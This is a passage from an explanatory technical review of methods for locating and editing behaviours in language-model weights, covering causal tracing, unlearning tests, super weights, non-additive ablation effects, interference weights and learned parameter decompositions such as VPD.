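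Tracing added little even in experiments where the choice of layer left much more variation unexplained. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and with other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise that tracing uses, a goal with little practical use in editing.

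Their explanation is that layers build up information in the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. A fact can therefore be easy to change in a layer that does not normally supply it. Tracing shows which activations carry the fact, but not necessarily which weights an edit can change to alter the answer.

The study did not test weight scores, so it doesn't show that a weight map is useless for choosing where to edit, but it does mean that a map's value for editing must be tested separately. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work by Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion for unlearning.

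In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) replied that the result depends on the kind of localisation. They edited facts in three models of seven to nine billion parameters. Choosing components by causal tracing or attribution patching often worked no better than training the whole model, which supports Hase and colleagues. But choosing the MLP layers that look up a fact made the edits more robust.

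They found those layers for facts about athletes by training simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, then picking the layers where accuracy rose quickly. They argue that methods that measure only the effect on the output tend to select later components that extract the fact and put it into words. Changing those components can leave the fact in the residual stream, where the model can still use it to answer a different question.

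Edits to the lookup layers held up better both when Guo and colleagues asked about the facts in multiple-choice form and when they retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested it on the other half. Editing randomly selected MLP layers worked less well, so leaving attention unedited does not fully explain the benefit. The method requires a researcher to work out the steps of the computation first, which is much harder for a behaviour such as refusal than for recalling an athlete's sport.

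### Testing against known storage

None of these studies had a known correct attribution to check against. Comparing two attribution methods measures their agreement, and both could be wrong. Boglioni and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding where to store the facts before the model learned them.

Researchers continued training two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters, on text that included 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight. They then tried to remove the details of some of the people with existing unlearning methods, and checked which weights the methods changed.

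Boglioni and colleagues scored precision as the probability that a method had changed a randomly chosen storage weight more, or in a more telling direction, than a randomly chosen non-storage weight. Guessing would score 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored only 0.515, although it suppressed the addresses well. A simple gradient method scored 0.915, but its score was high by design because they had restricted it to the correct weights.

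The restricted method was the hardest to reverse for addresses. After further training on other people's details, the models treated with existing methods leaked more of the addresses they were meant to have forgotten. For phone and licence numbers, the best existing method was just as hard to reverse.

A method can therefore suppress a fact without finding its weights, but finding them can make the removal last longer. This result supports localisation more than the 2023 one did. However, the test measures where unlearning methods make changes and does not score weight-times-gradient maps, although the same models could be used for that. The researchers also chose the storage weights at random, and a normally trained model may store facts very differently.

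Recent papers mostly treat locating a behaviour and editing it as separate questions. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) uses evidence about location as one input in choosing which weights to update. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), which is about removing people's identities from models that handle images and text, distinguishes the components involved in a behaviour from the places where an edit works. It uses weight transplants in addition to causal tracing, and finds that the MLP layers identified this way are important for selective removal.

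*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) combines patching with weight scores. Using 128 matched prompts, it patches layers first, then the attention and MLP parts of the layers that matter, then individual matrices. It then ranks weights by $|wg|$ only within the matrices that pass the patching test, to decide which weights to edit. The paper claims a causal role for the matrices, which it tested by patching, but not for the individual weights.

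## Why a high-scoring weight may not explain the behaviour

Suppose a weight scores high for refusing harmful requests, and the model stops refusing when a researcher zeroes it. The model may need that weight for everything it does, or the result may depend on which other weights are still in place, so the experiment does not establish that the weight is part of how the model refuses.

### Weights the whole model needs

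Yu and colleagues reported in 2024 that some language models contain a few "super weights", single parameters that the model can't function without. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on five models, using the positions Yu and colleagues had published. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on ARC-Easy, science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

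| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights out of more than a billion multiplied perplexity by 3,663. A model this damaged can no longer refuse harmful requests, recite memorised paragraphs or solve equations, so the two weights would pass a simple test of necessity for any of these behaviours.

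A super weight can be recognised by its effect on text unrelated to the behaviour being studied. Subramanian and colleagues ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text and found the weights behind the largest activation spikes at the same nine positions in every sample. A comparison set should catch such weights, but its scores are usually first-order estimates, which are least reliable for changes as drastic as removing a super weight. It is safer to zero the top-ranked weights one at a time and measure the loss on ordinary text. At the 8.4 seconds per ablation estimated earlier for an 8B model, checking the top hundred takes 14 minutes.

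The measured damage also depends on the test. OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly after its perplexity had risen more than 4,000-fold, because picking the most likely of four answers is much easier than writing text. A researcher who checked only accuracy on these questions would have seen moderate damage.

A large magnitude alone doesn't identify a super weight. In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights they found, and neither perplexity nor accuracy changed noticeably. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B were about 1.2, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, yet zeroing Qwen's had no noticeable effect.

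They also conclude that super weights don't occur in every language model, but the experiment can't establish this. Yu and colleagues had found the positions of super weights by tracing activation spikes, whereas the five unaffected models were tested only on their largest weights. No model was tested both ways, so Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2 may have super weights that are not among their largest. The paper is also inconsistent about how the weights were chosen for the two OLMo models. The methods section describes choosing them by size, but the results table credits their positions to Yu and colleagues.

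An important weight can also be a bad one to train. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the top 100 to 8,192 super weights, accuracy on ARC-Easy fell to chance in both OLMo models. Training 4,096 random weights in the same matrices of OLMo-1B raised accuracy to 64.2%, although they ran this control only once. They attribute the collapse to changing the important weights without adjusting the weights around them. The learning rate may also have contributed. Their optimiser moves every weight by a similar distance, which has a much larger effect when the weight multiplies a huge activation. They used one learning rate throughout, so training the super weights with a much smaller one would help test this.

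### Effects that don't add up

The two-weight example showed that removing two weights together can be harmless even if removing either one alone does damage. In a large model, such interactions could make single-unit scores useless for predicting what a group of units does. Mishra looked for this effect in the 250,880 MLP neurons of the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output.

The experiment ablated neurons in groups of different sizes and measured the rise in loss on the model's reasoning about maths problems. It did this separately on two halves of the problems and compared the resulting rankings. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.06 for single neurons, which is close to chance. It rose to 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100, and was above 0.8 for larger groups.

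The effects of ablating single neurons were too small to measure. Mishra estimated the measurement error by making a meaningless change to the model, no larger than a rounding error, which moved the loss by about 0.0001. The median effect of ablating a neuron was 0.000024, about a quarter of that.

Mishra then took 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared the effect of ablating each whole group with the sum of its members' separate effects. The sum was negative for all 50 groups, so if the effects simply added up, removing any of the groups would improve the model. But removing the whole group made the model worse in 90% of cases, and the typical group effect was about a tenth the size of the sum. Mishra concludes that the effects of individual neurons cancel out.

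Measurement error could produce the same pattern without any cancellation. Each effect is the loss after removal minus the intact model's loss, so an error in the intact model's loss is counted 100 times in the sum of individual effects but only once in the group effect. For example, if removing each neuron truly raises the loss by 0.000002, these effects add up, and the intact model's measured loss is too high by 0.00002, then the measured individual effects sum to −0.0018 while the measured group effect is 0.00018.

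| | True effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 0.000002 | −0.000018 |
| Sum of 100 separate neurons | 0.0002 | −0.0018 |
| All 100 removed together | 0.0002 | 0.00018 |

These made-up numbers give a negative sum, a positive group effect and a ratio of one to ten, much as in the experiment. This doesn't prove that the explanation is right, but a shared error would explain why the sum was negative in every group. Repeating the measurements at higher numerical precision could show whether it is right. Either way, an ablation can't confirm the importance of a typical single neuron in this model, and the importance of a typical single weight should be even harder to confirm.

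Gradient scores don't have this problem, since they don't come from subtracting two nearly equal losses. A score can therefore be numerically precise even when ablating that weight alone can't verify it, so researchers have to test groups of weights instead. They can zero the top 10%, 50% and 100% of the selected weights and compare each rise in loss with the sum of that group's scores. If the two diverge as the group grows, the individual scores shouldn't be read as shares of the total effect.

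### More than one set of weights can work

Orgad and colleagues compared two selections of refusal weights that had similar effects when removed but overlapped by only 0.02%. Taken at face value, this means that neither selection is the only set of refusal weights.

The figure alone doesn't support that conclusion, because the sets differ so much in size that, as explained earlier, about half of the smaller one may lie inside the larger. That would be far more than expected by chance. The smaller set was selected with the same thresholds as the set for harmful answers, which held at most about 0.001% of the model. If the same limit applies to the smaller set, the larger one, which is about 2,600 times its size, would hold at most about 2.6% of the model, and a random small set would have at most about that share of its weights in the larger one.

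Two methods could select sets of weights with nothing in common and both be correct. If a model multiplies a signal first by weight $a$ and then by weight $b$, zeroing either one removes the signal, so one method might select $a$ and the other $b$. Each weight is necessary, but a researcher who found only $a$ would be wrong to say that the behaviour is located there.

Orgad and colleagues report that the weights for writing harmful content, refusing, explaining harm and detecting it are largely disjoint, and they treat this as a sign that the abilities are separate. But if two selections of weights for the same behaviour can also be nearly disjoint, low overlap is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Their tests of what each pruned model can still do are much stronger evidence.

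If a new sample of examples or a different scoring method selects different weights, but removing them has the same effect, the selected set is probably not unique. A direct test is to exclude the first set and select a second from the remaining weights, using the intact model. If removing the second set disrupts the behaviour as much as removing the first, the accurate claim is that removing either set is enough to disrupt it.

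### Describing what one weight does

Even a weight that belongs on every list may have no role that anyone can put into words. The study by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, described at the start, had a language model write up to about 100 candidate rules for when each weight matters. To test a rule, they let the weight act only at the tokens that the rule picks out:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}}}.$$

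Here $L_{\text{rule}}$ is the loss with the weight active only where the rule applies, and $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss with the weight zeroed everywhere. The inverse is the recovery computed with the weight active only where the rule does *not* apply. A good rule has high recovery and a low inverse.

For example, suppose zeroing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3440. With the weight active only where the rule applies, the loss is 2.3404, so the recovery is 0.9. With the weight active everywhere else, the loss is 2.3436, so the inverse is 0.1. The rule's score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, both 0.9 here. A rule passes only if it scores at least 0.75 and covers no more than half of all tokens.

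The results depend heavily on how strict the test is. The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights with a rule that passed.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One check on new text | Ten checks on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

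An abstract for a conference version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the figures from the single check, 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. The ten-check figures are a better guide because many of the rules that passed once did so by luck. In Pythia, less than half of the variation in scores between weights persisted from one text sample to the next. Changing the language model that wrote the rules also shifted the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

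Where the method works, it can be more precise than studying neurons. For example, one neuron in the sparse code model responds to numbers, and the rules for its nine non-zero incoming weights distinguish one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases.

The low rate for dense models may mean that their weights have no simple role, or that the rules were too limited to describe it. Most rules checked for a particular token or its immediate neighbour, and none could track something like "inside an open quotation". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also sampled weights at random from the MLPs, and few of those in the dense models had much effect. The weights at the top of an attribution ranking are a tiny, unusual group and could be easier to describe. The same test would show whether they are. If the affected tokens have nothing in common, or if the best rule changes with each new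 sample, a researcher has no good basis for naming the weight after the behaviour.

### Interference weights

Some connections in a model are large but useless. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the study of a one-layer model mentioned earlier, attributes them to the limited size of the residual stream. The model has 4,096 tokens in its vocabulary, so there are 16.8 million direct connections from a current token to a possible next one. All of them pass through a residual stream with 256 dimensions, so the model can't set each connection independently. Strengthening one connection also strengthens others, and the study calls the irrelevant or harmful ones interference weights.

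Its main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model completes correctly by predicting "E" after "IN". Yet the strongest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The model can still predict correctly because other connections suppress "utions".

To separate size from effect, Transformer Circuits Thread uses a Fisher score:

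$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where $a$ lists the amounts that a connection adds to the logits, and the variance weights each token by the probability $p$ that the model gives it. Suppose one connection adds 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million, and another adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.2. Their scores are 0.0000045 and 0.08. The second connection is a third of the size but has about 18,000 times the effect. For "IN", ranking by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and "utions" drops to about a thousandth of the top scores.

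A connection's effectiveness doesn't show whether it helps or hurts the model. To find out, the researchers removed connections and measured the average change in loss. In a sample of 1,111 connections, the most effective were all helpful, but those in the middle of the range included both helpful and harmful ones. Determining whether a connection helped or hurt on average took up to a billion tokens of text, because a typical connection helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Signed scores based on a few hundred examples may therefore be unreliable, at least outside the very top of the ranking.

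One set of weights can also mislead when read alone. Position in the text made little overall difference to a feature that responds to line breaks in computer code, even though the feature's strongest direct connections came from positions. Position also affected the feature through attention, in almost exactly the opposite direction, so the two effects added up to a nearly constant offset.

These connections are products of the model's matrices, so zeroing one in the stored model would also change others. Each stored number in the embedding of "IN" contributes to 4,096 direct connections, one for each possible next token. Its importance score combines the effects of the useful connection to "E", the harmful one to "utions" and thousands of others. A high score shows that the combined effect matters on the chosen examples, but the number has no single function.

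### Splitting matrices into learned parts

If single weights are the wrong unit, researchers can try to learn a better one. Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any input. A small example shows what this can gain:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}}_{A} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}}_{B}.$$

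Suppose every input to the matrix is proportional to $(1, 1)$ or $(1, -1)$, and that these represent two different things, such as singular and plural. The stored matrix uses both of its non-zero weights on every input, so their scores can't separate the two cases. But $B$ turns $(1, 1)$ into zero and $A$ turns $(1, -1)$ into zero, so each part handles one kind of input. If the two rows belong to different attention heads, each part spans both heads, and attributing behaviour to heads would miss this division too.

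The first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), came out in 2025. It looked for parts that add up to the original weights, are as simple as possible, and are rarely needed. Each part covered the whole model and took as much memory as the model itself, so the method didn't scale. Later that year, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) used smaller parts. Each belongs to one matrix and has the form $u v^\top$, so it reads the input along direction $v$ and writes along direction $u$. SPD tested which parts a model needs by weakening random combinations of them.

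Bushnaq and colleagues build on this in their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). A second network, trained alongside the parts, takes the model's activations as input and gives each part an importance between 0 and 1 at each token. Parts with importance 1 must stay at full strength, but those with importance 0 can be set to any combination of strengths from 0 to 1, and the model's predictions should hardly change. There are too many combinations to test them all, so VPD tries random ones and uses gradients to search for those that change the predictions most. Other terms in the training loss keep the number of important parts low and penalise parts that are needed too often.

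Testing combinations guards against the cancellation discussed above. Suppose two parts add 5 and −5 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only removed them together would classify both as unimportant. Removing just one changes the output by 5, so VPD classifies both as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to the four-layer model mentioned at the start, which they had trained themselves. They left out the embeddings, which hold more than half of its 67 million parameters, and decomposed the remaining 24 matrices. VPD used 9,972 of the 38,912 available parts, with about 205 important at a typical token. Doubling or quadrupling the number available did not increase the number used. This is encouraging because methods that decompose activations tend to split their features into ever narrower ones when more features are allowed.

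Some parts have clear roles. One pair in layer 1 makes the model attend to recent tokens, and removing the pair's contribution weakens that attention in every head that had it. Others are more local, such as a part mostly in a single head that responds to verbs in phrases like "there is" and "it seems".

### How faithful the parts are

The parts nearly add up to the original matrices. Using all of them, without the small remainder, gives a loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Keeping only the parts marked important raises the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that level after 8 to 12% of its training, so the parts marked unimportant matter collectively.

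The gap is bigger under the adversarial search, which looks for the most damaging way to weaken the unimportant parts. The table shows how far this moves the predictions from the original.

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* argues that if a network's parts are simple, rarely needed, add up to the whole network and still behave like the original model, they must reflect real structure. The evidence doesn't fully meet that standard, because a determined search can still ruin the predictions by changing only parts that should not matter. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this and think much better robustness is possible. They don't want perfect robustness, because a search can also exploit random interference that would never matter in normal use, but they don't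 yet have a rule for how much robustness is enough.

The search does expose explanations that are too simple. For "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When the researchers looked for the fewest parts that could produce this word, they found six, arranged in two pathways. One carried the information that a princess is female, and the other responded to the verb "lost". With only these six parts active, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. But when the search weakened the other parts in the most damaging way, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set chosen to withstand such changes had 150 parts and kept the probability at 0.443.

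The same warning applies to learned masks, which usually switch off everything outside the selected set and can also exaggerate a behaviour. Restoring random portions of the excluded weights is a simple first check.

### What learned parts gain and what they cost

Learned parts can span several heads, and their importance varies by token, whereas a single score per weight is the same for every token. Removing a learned part has the same effect even after a change of basis inside a head, because the change rewrites the part along with its matrix. Each part also has a direction it reads and a direction it writes, so a researcher can get some idea of what an edit will do before making it.

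Bushnaq and colleagues found a learned part of a model that responds to the "eyes" of an emoticon, such as a colon, and changed its output so that the model would predict "o", making a surprised face. The edit worked without any training. However, conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they picked an easy case. The experiment supports the claim that the part is involved in emoticons, but it doesn't yet show that learned parts are a better tool for editing than fine-tuning.

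Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim object that a learned decomposition may reflect its training objective as much as the model. VPD's loss has five terms, and researchers have to choose how to balance them. Using the model's existing weights involves no such choice, and those weights are what a researcher ultimately has to change. Decomposition doesn't remove interference either, since similar spurious connections are expected between learned parts, according to Transformer Circuits Thread. Bushnaq and colleagues also use gradients to link parts, and these underestimate effects when attention is saturated, just as gradient scores for weights do.

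The description isn't obviously shorter than the original. The 24 matrices contain 28 million weights. Each part needs between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix, so the 9,972 parts together need between 15 and 38 million. The saving comes at each token, where 205 parts contain less than 3% as many numbers as the matrices have weights.

Scale is the main practical obstacle to using VPD. Scoring every weight of an 8B model takes one gradient pass over a few hundred examples. VPD has to train thousands of parts and an extra network, with repeated adversarial searches during training. The model it has been shown to work on is also about 120 times smaller. Scoring the existing weights is the obvious choice for testing whether removing a few of them will stop a behaviour. Learned parts are more promising for working out what the model computes. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest narrowing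 the task by decomposing a model for only one kind of text, or by decomposing only the change that fine-tuning made to its weights.
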